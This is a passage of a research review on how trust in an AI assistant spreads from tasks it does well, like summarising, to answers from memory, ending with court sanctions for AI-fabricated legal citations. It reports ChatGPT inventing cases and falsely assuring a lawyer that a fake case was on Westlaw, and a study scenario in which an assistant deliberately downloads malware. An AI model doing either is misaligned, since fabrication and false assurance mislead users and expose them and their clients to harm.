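After ten answers with full feedback, the Bayesian's estimate has fallen 12.5 points. The estimate of a user who adjusts half as much at each step has fallen 6.25 points, to about 79%, which is still 19 points too high.

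The delay can change what the user does. If they check answers only when they expect less than 75% accuracy, the Bayesian would start checking after seven typical outcomes, and the half-speed learner after about 40.

Slow learning also limits how much over-trust can come from a task the assistant does well. Suppose the same user had started the picture questions at 70%, again with a weight of 10, and seen nine correct answers out of ten. A Bayesian would finish at 80% and the half-speed learner at 75%. At a carryover of 0.3, the half-speed learner would start the next task 1.5 points lower than the Bayesian. A short run of good summaries may therefore raise a user's expectations only slightly, though months of them could raise expectations a great deal.

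Participants learned the correct answer after every trial. Biswas and colleagues point out that some real work gives similar feedback, such as code that either runs or fails. Answers from the assistant's memory often come without such feedback, and a user who never checks them will go on expecting 85% accuracy.

### From belief to delegation

People who believed more in the assistant let it answer more often. In the main regression, the odds of delegating were about 1.2 times as high for every 10 extra points of belief. With belief held constant, the odds were about 14% lower for every 10 extra points of confidence in their own ability. Biswas and colleagues conclude that belief was the stronger influence.

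At the same stated belief, participants were also more likely to hand over a picture question than a grammar item, with odds more than three times as high. Perhaps they felt surer of their own grammar or found the picture questions more tiresome.

Together, the two regressions give a rough estimate of how much the spillover changed behaviour. Moving from a previous task at 30% to one at 90% raised the starting belief by about 5 points. In the delegation regression, a 5-point rise would increase a 50% chance of delegating to about 52%. This estimate assumes that belief causes delegation, which the regression cannot prove, but it suggests that ten trials of good work on one task had only a slight effect on reliance at the start of the next. The effect could be larger for answers from memory, because people who ask for a fact they do not know have little confidence in their own answer and so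 less reason not to delegate.

The experiment did not compare answers drawn from supplied documents with answers given from memory. Each of the three tasks gave the assistant something to work on, either a sentence, a set of travel data or a picture. The picture questions came from a collection that requires outside knowledge, so they were probably the most similar to recall, and the assistant did best on them. The experiment shows that beliefs about an assistant can carry over between tasks. It did not measure how strongly they carry over from a summary to a citation given from memory, and that figure could be higher or lower than 0.3.

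### Spillover between languages

In an earlier study, *Mind the Gap!* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2025), the same three researchers asked 32 bilingual writers to write two advertisements for the World Wildlife Fund, one in English and one in Spanish. Half wrote the English one first. All had a writing assistant built on Llama 3.1, a small open model that followed instructions better in English than in Spanish. The researchers counted how often writers asked the assistant to draft new text, which measures use rather than stated trust.

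The 16 people who started in English asked for an English draft 28 times. The 16 who had already written in Spanish asked for one only 10 times, although the English tool was the same. Their finished English advertisements also resembled the tool's suggestions less. In Spanish, however, the writers who had started in English asked for more drafts than those who had started in Spanish. The researchers interpret this as a violation of choice independence, the principle that a person should judge each option on its own merits, regardless of what happened with an unrelated one.

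Both the English and the Spanish results compare the same two groups of 16, so they are not separate confirmations. The same people used the English tool heavily at the start and the Spanish tool heavily later. A few keen users who landed by chance in the English-first group would be enough to produce both results. If the effect is real, good experience in English encouraged people to use a weaker tool in Spanish, which is the kind of spillover that leads to over-trust. It did no visible harm here. When the researchers showed the advertisements to several hundred readers, donations did not depend on the order in which the writers had worked in the two languages.

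Biswas and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments in that paper. In the first, by Erlei and colleagues, an AI system made a systematic error on one of two prediction tasks, and people then delegated less to it on the other task, where its predictions were as good as possible. In the second, Pareek and colleagues had people classify familiar and unfamiliar things with an AI's help. Participants used the AI's performance on the familiar things to judge how far to trust it on the unfamiliar ones.

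That second design resembles the case of documents and recall because participants could check the AI's answers on things they knew, just as a user can compare a summary with the document in front of them. When the AI answers from memory, the user often has no such check and may judge the answer by the AI's record on the answers they could check.

### Failures that spread between AI systems

Distrust can also pass from one AI system to others. In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) used a survey experiment to test whether one algorithm's poor performance puts people off unrelated algorithms. According to a summary by Biswas and colleagues (2026), it does so by changing people's sense of what humans and AI can achieve together.

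Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, studied moral failures instead of errors. About 720 people read about a chatbot or human assistant that either deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind at work or followed normal procedure. They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely chatbots or human assistants in general were to act immorally. The misconduct raised the rating for chatbots from 2.74 to 3.93 and for human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49, and the two increases did not differ significantly.

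A second experiment, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and asked about all AIs and all humans. One AI's misconduct raised the rating for AIs in general from 2.51 to 3.61, while one human's misconduct barely changed the rating for humans, from 4.05 to 4.15. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans, though they did not test this explanation. They also cite 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues on government welfare programmes, in which people generalised from one AI's mistake to other AIs more readily than from one person's mistake to other people.

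If people think of AI systems as one group, they are even more likely to treat a single assistant's summaries and recalled facts as coming from one source. But these experiments all start with a failure, and when distrust spreads from a failure, people rely on AI too little. The experiments also used invented scenarios or surveys, and Manoli and colleagues asked about morality rather than accuracy. None of them shows that one system's success makes people accept another's mistakes.

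### Habits and preferences on new tasks

People may also keep using an assistant on new tasks without having learned anything about how good it is at them. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 592 people on simple tasks such as adding two numbers or finding a spelling mistake. Some had to do two tasks with a chatbot, some did two without it, and a control group answered a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two different easy tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot.

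Participants who had worked with the chatbot used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. Those who had worked alone used it no less than the control group, so the difference came from the earlier use of AI. People who used the chatbot took about seven seconds longer per task than those who did not.

This is a much bigger change in behaviour than the one or two points the three-task experiment implies, but the two studies measured different things. Yu and colleagues counted anyone who sent the chatbot at least one message, including people who only wanted to double-check their own answer. They did not vary its accuracy, and they acknowledge that participants may simply have carried on with what they had been doing. A habit of asking can still lead to over-reliance. Someone who has spent the morning using an assistant for summaries may ask it a factual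 question because the window is open, without considering whether it is likely to answer correctly.

Other attitudes seem to carry over less. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, showed 121 people three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. Participants most often chose the adviser that argued from their own values but recommended the opposite choice, at 40% of the time. This preference disappeared when they chose among the same advisers for new tasks, such as answering a hostile comment or screening job candidates. The favourite lost 12.9 percentage points compared with an adviser that shared both their values and their choice.

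Participants also turned down all three advisers more often when the adviser would act for them (38% of cases) than when they would only consult it (12%). The choices were hypothetical, and Park and colleagues did not vary how accurate the advisers were. For the new tasks, participants had to rely on their impressions of the advisers' earlier replies, without seeing how any adviser would handle the work. The results therefore concern what people want from an adviser more than how competent they think it is.

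In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files and send messages, for five everyday tasks. The students' average trust was between 3.80 and 3.95 out of 5 for four of the tasks, but 3.10 for writing and sending an email to a professor. Their desire to approve the agent's action beforehand was also much stronger for the email than for the other tasks.

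This result doesn't rule out people carrying trust from task to task. The students rated the agent after seeing it do each task, so they may have revised the expectations they started with, and they also thought it had done the email least well. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people may carry over a general sense of an agent's competence but decide anew for each task how much control to give it. For example, a lawyer who gets good summaries from an assistant might think better of its case law, but still insist on approving every email it sends.

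## What people infer from seeing a model succeed

In the three-task experiment, people carried over only a small part of their belief in the assistant from one task to the next. This is an average, and belief probably carries over far more between some pairs of tasks than others. Someone who sees a model solve an equation may expect it to manage physics, but conclude nothing about its ability to judge poetry. People seem to base these inferences on how similar the tasks look and how hard each would be for a person. When a user moves from a supplied document to a question with no source, these two cues can support opposite conclusions.

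### The human generalisation function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, gave these inferences a name, the human generalisation function. Its input is one question and a model's answer to it, and its output is a person's belief that the model will answer some other question correctly. They measured its effect as a change in belief:

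change = belief about question B after seeing the answer to A − belief about B beforehand

In the researchers' online survey, people estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and estimated again. They collected 18,972 examples. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections and ranged from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

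Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's belief, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change beliefs. They showed more of those pairs in later rounds. The data therefore contain more changes of belief than random pairs would produce.

People's inferences were fairly predictable. When given two pairs of questions, only one of which had changed people's beliefs, BERT picked the right pair about 81% of the time. A simple formula that used only whether the model had answered question A correctly was right 60% of the time, and adding whether both questions came from the same task raised that to 69%. People evidently responded to the content of the questions as well as their subject.

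BERT's predictions also suggest that failures change beliefs more often than successes. Over 10,000 random pairs, the average predicted chance that beliefs would change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to change beliefs about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to. If this holds for everyday use, one visible mistake would reduce over-trust more than a few good summaries would increase it.

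### Why a more capable model could do worse

A model can improve on every kind of question and still make more errors in use, because people choose what to ask it. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. One answers all arithmetic questions correctly but fails at everything else. The other can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user who recognises the weaker model as an arithmetic tool will give it only arithmetic and get no wrong answers. A user who decides that the stronger model "knows mathematics" may give it all three kinds of question in equal numbers, and a third of the answers will be wrong.

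To look for this effect, the researchers asked eight real models 500 pairs of questions and used BERT to estimate people's belief that the model would answer correctly. Each right answer scored the estimated belief, and each wrong answer scored α × (1 − belief), where α is the weight on errors. They rescaled the total to between 0 and 1. A user with a given α would rely on the model only when their belief reached α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99.

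At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models (0.569) and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the worst (0.466). At 99%, GPT-4 had the worst score (0.379) and Alpaca the best (0.392). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can inspire false confidence. A capable model gives observers more successes to generalise from, and those successes also make them more confident that it will correctly answer questions it will get wrong.

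The reversal is small, with the two models only a point or two apart. When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on wrong answers, so both figures mean that people would have given the model slightly more than a 60% chance of being right on questions it got wrong. GPT-4 also made fewer errors, so its figure rests on fewer cases. The researchers used estimated beliefs to simulate which questions people would hand over, instead of having participants choose.

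All eight models are now obsolete, but people may continue to make the same kind of mistake about newer ones. Survey respondents who saw a version of Llama 2 correctly track the positions of players in a football team became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical puzzle, but it failed. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats it as a general feature of AI that a model may answer one prompt correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks similar.

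### Hard tasks as evidence of ability

Similarity cannot explain why a wrong answer to a basic question should affect beliefs about a difficult one. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people judge AI much as they judge a student. They assume that a model has one level of ability within a field, and that tasks in that field run from easy to hard. They also assume that what is hard for people is hard for the model. Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection, and write it as:

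perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

When λ is 1, a person judges difficulty for the model entirely by human standards. When it is 0, there is no projection.

An invented example shows why success on a hard task is then such strong evidence of a model's ability. Suppose a model is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong model solves 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, while a weak model solves 50% and 10%. The table shows the probabilities, in per cent, that a person reasoning correctly from these assumptions should assign.

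| What the person sees | Chance that the model is strong | Expected accuracy on easy tasks | Expected accuracy on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50 | 70 | 30 |
| Success on an easy task | 64 | 76 | 36 |
| Success on a hard task | 83 | 83 | 43 |
| Failure on a hard task | 36 | 64 | 24 |
| Failure on an easy task | 17 | 57 | 17 |

A strong model is five times as likely as a weak one to succeed on a hard task, but less than twice as likely to succeed on an easy one. Seeing a model succeed on a hard task therefore raises people's expectations by 13 points, compared with 6 for an easy task. This reasoning is sound if the same tasks are hard for the model and for people. Otherwise, success on a task people find hard may be little evidence that the model will succeed on tasks they find easy.

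Dreyfuss and Raux tested the idea with 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. They measured each problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. In August 2023, ChatGPT answered 82% of the problems correctly, compared with 67% for the average person. It did about equally well on easy and hard problems, so a problem's difficulty for people did not predict how well ChatGPT would do on it.

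Participants used a problem's difficulty for humans to predict whether ChatGPT would solve it. In one experiment, 911 people predicted ChatGPT's answers and 222 others predicted those of a randomly chosen person. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, predicted accuracy fell by about 3 points for ChatGPT and nearly 7 for a person. Participants expected ChatGPT to get around 90% of the easiest problems right and 65% of the hardest. They overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

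The researchers then showed each participant one problem that ChatGPT had either solved or failed, and measured how this changed their belief that it would solve another. A success raised belief more if the solved problem was harder. About 7% of people had failed the easy problems in this part, and about 87% had failed the hard ones. The regression slope of 0.164 implies that success on a hard problem raised belief by about 13 points more than success on an easy one (0.164 × the 80-point gap in failure rates). Difficulty mattered less after failures. Belief fell about 5 points further when ChatGPT had failed an easy problem than when it had failed a hard one.

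This is good evidence that people find hard successes impressive, but the experiment never measured how a hard success affects trust on an easy task. Participants always had to predict the answer to one of the hardest problems, because beliefs about easy problems were already too close to 100% to rise much. The experiment therefore compared how hard and easy successes changed beliefs about a hard problem. Dreyfuss and Raux also point out that a hard success may have counted for more partly because the solved problem and the predicted one were both hard.

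Projection, or using what people find hard to predict where a model will fail, is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows little about AI, but how well it works depends on the task. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with thousands of people on a newspaper word puzzle. It found correlations of 0.28 to 0.42 between human difficulty and the models' miss rates, so projection was somewhat helpful there. But *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that exam questions which students find hard are often trivial for models. Models can also fail at tasks that people find easy. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on visual tasks such as counting tangled loops, while the best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%.

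### Choosing what to hand over

A false belief about easy tasks does harm when it leads people to delegate them to an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux ran another experiment with two sets of mathematics problems. People got 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school problems right, while the AI got 66% of each set right. The best policy was therefore to use the AI only for the high-school problems.

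Participants made 60 practice decisions, each time giving a problem to a person or to the AI and then learning whether the answer was right. They then chose who would do ten more problems from each set, for a larger reward. The theory predicts that people who project will adopt the AI for everything or for nothing. If they see it beat humans on hard problems, they infer that it is more able and so must also beat humans on easy ones.

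The researchers also tried to weaken projection by changing how the AI looked. Some participants worked with "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and typed out its answers like a chatbot. Others used the same AI presented as a black box with no human features. With Morgan, 34% of 59 participants used the AI for both sets, compared with 15% of 58 with the black box. The share who chose the best policy was 55% with Morgan and 73% with the black box.

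A participant who handed every problem to Morgan could expect to lose 1.2 correct answers out of the ten easy problems. That loss is modest, but it came after 60 rounds of practice with feedback. Participants' expectations about the two sets of problems were also more strongly correlated for Morgan than for the black box. A human-like presentation may therefore encourage people to treat an assistant's different abilities as a single ability.

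One weakness of the result is that an earlier, larger sample of 309 people also showed less wholesale adoption with the black box, but no increase in the best choice. The researchers attribute the lack of increase to participants misjudging which set of problems was harder, so they labelled the problems by school level for the second sample. Another weakness is that the black box also lowered participants' general expectations of the AI, though controlling for those expectations left the main effect almost unchanged.

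### Which failures damage trust

Outside mathematics, Dreyfuss and Raux studied Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. Dewey matches each question to a bank of answers that people have checked, so a typical mistake is a good answer to the wrong question. The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents three useful replies from real conversations, followed by two useless ones. Half the participants saw useless replies based on misunderstandings that a person might make, while the other half saw replies that were equally useless but stranger. For example, when asked which car seat to buy, the chatbot might explain where to install one, or recommend a brand of baby food.

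The stranger errors reduced expected accuracy by 80% more, and stated trust by 75% more. At the end, 39% of those who had seen strange errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) used the chatbot. With so few users, the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in link choice.

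This study suggests that trust should fall sharply when people discover a fabricated citation, because few honest colleagues would make such an error. It is not evidence that impressive successes cause over-trust, because it varied the failures and kept the successes the same.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that did not find the expected effect on reliance. In it, 577 people saw an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from simple to complex. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, each worth $0.50 if the tool succeeded. A bid measures reliance better than a rating because a participant who overestimates the tool loses money.

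More errors lowered the average bid, from $0.27 after one error to $0.21 after five. Bids did not differ significantly between participants who saw errors on easy diagrams ($0.23 on average) and those who saw errors on hard ones ($0.25). But errors on easy diagrams lowered participants' ratings of how useful AI would be to them. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an odd pattern of errors as long as it is easy to learn.

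The result is weaker evidence against the projection theory than it seems. Everyone saw all ten diagrams, so those who saw the tool fail on easy ones also saw it succeed on hard ones. In the invented example above, a hard success and an easy failure together leave the chance of a strong model at 50%, and so do an easy success and a hard failure. Similarly, in the Rasch model, the simplest that test designers use, an estimate of ability depends only on how many questions in a set a person gets right, not on which ones. The mathematics experiment showed each participant a single success or failure, with no second result to offset it. A user who sees only an assistant's impressive successes is closer to the position of those participants.

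### Trust transfer between robot tasks

*Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2019) measured task similarity and difficulty together in an experiment with 32 people. They watched a household robot that could fetch objects or move around a room, and a simulated self-driving car that could park or handle junctions. Participants first sorted the tasks by type and difficulty. They then rated from 1 to 7 how far they trusted the robot to do three of the tasks, watched it succeed or fail at two others, and rated their trust again.

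Trust changed for both types of task, but more for the type participants had watched. After they watched the household robot, their trust in a similar task differed from their trust in the task they had seen by 0.28 points on average, compared with 1.78 points for a task of a different type.

Among people who had seen the self-driving car succeed, the gap was 1.25 points when the new task was easier than the one they had watched, and 2.43 when it was harder. Soh and colleagues report the same pattern for the household robot, although they swap its two averages in their text. They conclude that trust transfers more readily from hard tasks to easy ones. Distrust seemed to transfer more readily from easy tasks to hard ones, but that result was not statistically significant.

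The gap between trust in easy and hard tasks is an imperfect measure of transfer. People presumably trusted the car less on hard tasks before they had seen it do anything, so someone who watches it complete an easy task will still show a large gap, even if that success raised trust in both equally. The finding that trust transfers more between similar tasks is better supported, because the researchers also compared ratings from before and after the demonstration. All the ratings are of stated trust, and each participant saw only two demonstrations for each robot.

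### From a contract to a case

Suppose a lawyer gives an assistant a 200-page contract, and it produces a clear summary within a minute. The lawyer then asks for the leading case on whether one of the clauses is enforceable, and the assistant answers from memory. A person would need many hours to summarize the contract, but a specialist might name the case at once. If the lawyer judges the assistant by human standards, the summary is strong evidence of ability, and naming the case seems easy by comparison. Projection therefore predicts that the lawyer will have high trust in the assistant's answer about the case.

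This prediction is inferred from experiments with mathematics problems and robots, and it needs its own test. One weakness is that Dreyfuss and Raux defined difficulty as the share of people who fail, but a competent lawyer with enough time rarely fails to summarise a contract. The task is long rather than difficult, and nobody in these experiments judged a model by the hours it saved. Participants in the mathematics experiment also knew whether ChatGPT's answer was right. The lawyer has seen a summary appear quickly and read well, but cannot tell from that whether it is accurate.

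The lawyer might also trust the case without having seen the digest, because naming a leading case seems easy. Any over-trust would then not be spillover from the digest. The trust may also be justified if the case is a leading one, since models recall widely discussed facts well.

The prediction is different if trust carries over only between tasks that seem similar. If the lawyer sees summarising as reading and naming a case as knowledge, little trust should carry over from one to the other. Vafa and colleagues found no change in people's beliefs for most pairs of questions, and people's trust in robots depended heavily on the type of task.

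A survey of students shows that some users do separate the two. For *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) asked 115 students at the University of Edinburgh to rate their trust in ChatGPT for different tasks on a scale of 1 to 5. Summarising had the highest average, 3.05, and sourcing references the lowest, 2.19. One student said they had started to trust ChatGPT for gathering information, then looked up its references and found that they did not exist. Component-specific trust should develop this way, but in this case it depended on the student checking the references.

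The same students gave information gathering an average of 2.86, close to their rating for summarising. They seem to have been wary of references in particular, not of everything a model might say from memory. A lawyer may be wary of the leading case a model names if they see it as a reference, but may not be if they see it as legal information.

Trust in sourcing references was also the task rating most closely correlated with overall trust in ChatGPT (0.31). Bouyzourn and Birch see this as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. The correlation cannot establish that, because students who trust ChatGPT in general may simply be more willing to trust its references. Trust in summarising had about zero correlation with overall trust, which does not fit a simple account in which good summaries build general trust.

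It is also unclear which kind of similarity a lawyer would notice. Reading and recalling are different activities, but a lawyer may regard both requests as one piece of legal research because they concern the same clause. An experiment could separate projection from similarity by varying what lawyers see before they ask for the case. One group would watch the assistant summarise a 200-page contract, a second would watch it summarise a one-page letter, a third would watch it answer a simple legal question from memory, and a fourth would see nothing. Every answer shown would be confirmed as correct. If projection dominates, lawyers who saw the contract summarised should accept the case unchecked more often than those who saw the letter summarised. If similarity of activity dominates, lawyers who saw the assistant answer from memory should accept it most often. If those who saw nothing accepted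 the case as often as the other groups, the over-trust would come from how easy the question looks.

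## Court sanctions for fabricated citations since 2023

Many lawyers have filed documents citing cases that a model invented, and judges have questioned some of these lawyers under oath about how it happened. The court records show what lawyers relied on when their clients' cases and their own careers were at stake, which no experiment described so far could do. However, the records are weaker evidence of why the lawyers relied on it.

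### Mata v. Avianca

In the best-known case, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year time limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit. The federal judge described how they went about it in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023).

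Steven Schwartz, who had practised for about 30 years and only in state courts, did the research. His firm's subscription to Fastcase, a legal database, gave him limited access to federal cases. He had never used ChatGPT but had heard of it from the press and his family, and he assumed that it was "like a super search engine". He first asked it to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the time limit, and it gave a general answer that cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT made them up.

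Schwartz did some checking and found two of the cases on Fastcase. He also looked for the full text of one case, *Varghese*, and could not find it, though his testimony leaves unclear whether he looked before he first cited the case or only before the court received a copy. In a sworn declaration published by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, he said he had asked ChatGPT for the full cases and each time received what it called a "brief excerpt". He assumed it was picking out the relevant passages. At some point he also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It replied that the case existed and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial legal databases.

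A second lawyer, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief because Schwartz had no licence to practise in that court. LoDuca read it for style and opened none of the cases. He relied on Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, although he knew Schwartz did not practise in federal court. LoDuca's trust carried over from familiar to unfamiliar work, but it was trust in a person rather than an AI.

Avianca's lawyers soon told the court that they could not find most of the cases. Mata's lawyers did not withdraw the brief, and when Castel ordered them to produce the decisions, they filed ChatGPT's excerpts. They admitted what had happened on 25 May 2023, twelve weeks after filing the brief. Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith by avoiding facts they had good reason to suspect and by making misleading statements. He imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly, and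 ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented opinion.

Schwartz clearly trusted ChatGPT too much, but that trust cannot have carried over from answers drawn from supplied sources, because he had not previously received a series of good summaries from it. Finding two cases on Fastcase may have reassured him, though Castel does not record him giving that as a reason.

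### The duty to check

Castel applied Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under this rule, anyone who presents a paper to a US federal court certifies, to the best of their knowledge and after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances, that its legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing the law. An invented opinion is not existing law. The duty continues for as long as the lawyer defends the paper, and the firm normally shares responsibility for a violation.

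The standard for sanctions depends on who raises the problem. If the other side asks for sanctions, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. If the lawyer does neither, the judge can impose sanctions for unreasonable conduct. A judge in Castel's court acting without such a request must find bad faith. A lawyer who strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it can be treated as knowing it.

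Many state courts have similar rules. In Delaware, Vice Chancellor Will wrote in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026) that lawyers cannot fulfill the duty by relying on a paralegal, much less on an AI program. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, Florida explicitly requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately.

In England, the High Court ruled on two cases together in June 2025, as *Ayinde v Haringey*. It held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work, and that the same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. In the second case, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 cases he cited did not exist. The court listed its powers, from public admonition and costs orders to striking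 out a case, contempt proceedings and referral to the police.

These duties all concern reliance rather than trust, so judges ask what a lawyer checked and have little reason to find out how accurate the lawyer expected the tool to be.

### From a warning to the loss of a case

Most financial penalties have been small. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed a public database of such cases in October 2026. It found 587 US entries involving lawyers, of which 158 recorded a payment. The median payment was $3,000. These payments include fines and awards of the other side's legal fees. In 116 entries, the lawyer received a professional sanction. An entry may record only a warning or an admonishment.

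The outcomes below come from Castel and from Vaquill's reading of the orders, except those for Garner and Scott, which come from Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*.

| Case | Court and date | Who filed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garner v. Kadince | Utah, May 2025 | Lawyers | $1,000 |
| Fletcher v. Experian | Federal appeals court, February 2026 | Lawyer | $2,500 |
| Mata v. Avianca | Federal court in New York, June 2023 | Lawyers | $5,000 and letters to the client and judges |
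| Lnu v. Blanche | Federal appeals court, June 2026 | Lawyers | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from that court |
| People v. Crabill | Colorado, November 2023 | Lawyer | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served |
| Couvrette v. Wisnovsky | Federal court in Oregon, December 2025 and March 2026 | Lawyers | $110,204 |
| Scott v. Federal National Mortgage Association | Maine, June 2023 | Person without a lawyer | Complaint dismissed, with the other side's fees and costs to pay |

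The size of a penalty is a poor measure of how much someone over-trusted a tool, because it depends heavily on what the person did once the problem came to light. Castel wrote that the record would look quite different if Mata's lawyers had admitted the truth quickly. In Fletcher, the appeals court said it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. In Crabill, the lawyer discovered the problem before a hearing, kept quiet and then blamed an intern.

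### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting these decisions in April 2025, when he noticed how little data there was. His database lists rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. Charlotin says he does not track all fake citations or all uses of AI in court.

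*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by late November 2026. The count for 2026 was 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. That is about four rulings a day in the third quarter and two a day in the fourth. In December 2025, Charlotin had told Ochsner that he was seeing five or six a day (*AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*).

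Reporting lag probably explains part of the fall. Vaquill found 2,184 cases in the 10 October version, so Charlotin added 150 in the next six weeks. Only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of those additions were older rulings. The third quarter has 86 fewer cases than the first, and late additions could close some of that gap. The fourth-quarter figure is the least complete and is weak evidence so far.

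Rulings also come months after the filings they concern. In Leiske v. Kidd, the Delaware case in which Will explained the duty to check, the lawyers filed their brief in January 2026 and the court penalised one of them in November. Rulings from late 2026 can therefore concern work done with 2025 models, and any effect of newer models will take months to appear in full.

People without lawyers account for 885 of the 1,492 US entries that Vaquill counted, or 59%. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that more than 800 entries worldwide involve licensed lawyers. US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by October. An earlier analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, which covered rulings up to October 2025, found that 90% of the law firms involved were small firms or lawyers working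 alone. Such firms may have weaker research subscriptions, as Schwartz's did. He told Castel that ChatGPT had become his "last resort", and someone with no other way to find a case may rely on an answer without trusting it very much.

Only 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers list the AI tool used. About 57 of those list ChatGPT or a GPT model, 14 list Claude, and between 30 and 40 list a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel or Lexis. ChatGPT may appear most often because so many people use it.

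### How large the problem is

Charlotin does not think there are many cases, all things considered. He told Robert that hallucination is mostly a technical issue, and he attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. This fits the evidence that models with web search invent far fewer references. It is also plausible given how much legal work now involves AI. If use has grown while rulings have fallen, rulings per AI-assisted filing have fallen even faster.

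Researchers who tracked Canadian decisions were more alarmed than Charlotin by similar numbers. They reported in Law360 Canada that they had found 211 nonexistent cases in 111 decisions between January 2024 and March 2026, and called the problem systemic. They and Charlotin disagree partly because neither has a total number of AI-assisted filings to compare the count with. The 111 decisions could be a tiny share of such filings in Canada or a worrying one.

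The rate of fabrication is easier to estimate in academic publishing, where the total number of references checked is known. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 hallucinated citations appeared in 2025 alone. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of such errors. In court, an opposing lawyer has a strong motive to look up every case, so a fake is probably more likely to be caught there than in a reference list. Invented references may therefore be much more common in work that nobody has a reason to check.

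### From invented cases to misdescribed ones

The fall in rulings could also mean that errors have become harder to spot. An article in *Texas Lawyer*, which Robert links to, suggested in November 2026 that subtler errors may be replacing fake citations. This would match Fan and colleagues' finding outside the courts that web search removed most fabricated citations but left many unsupported ones.

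Checking that a case exists is quick. Free Law Project, the non-profit for which Hicks writes, offers a free tool that looks up a citation, and software developers can use it to check a whole brief at once. But someone has to read the case to find out whether it supports the point. A lawyer who looks up twenty citations and finds that they all exist may feel reassured about the brief without having checked whether the cases support its arguments. Hicks also describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily on their client's behalf, or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside.

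In Leiske v. Kidd, such an error survived a correction. In January 2026, the defendants told the Delaware Court of Chancery that the plaintiffs' brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI to revise the brief without checking the result and filed a new version. According to Will, the new version removed the quotation marks around the false statements of law but kept the statements. One of them cited a real case, Perconti v. Thornton Oil, for a principle about the financial interests of company fiduciaries, but that case concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit and does not contain the principle. The lawyer still insisted to the court that the authorities were real and supported the argument.

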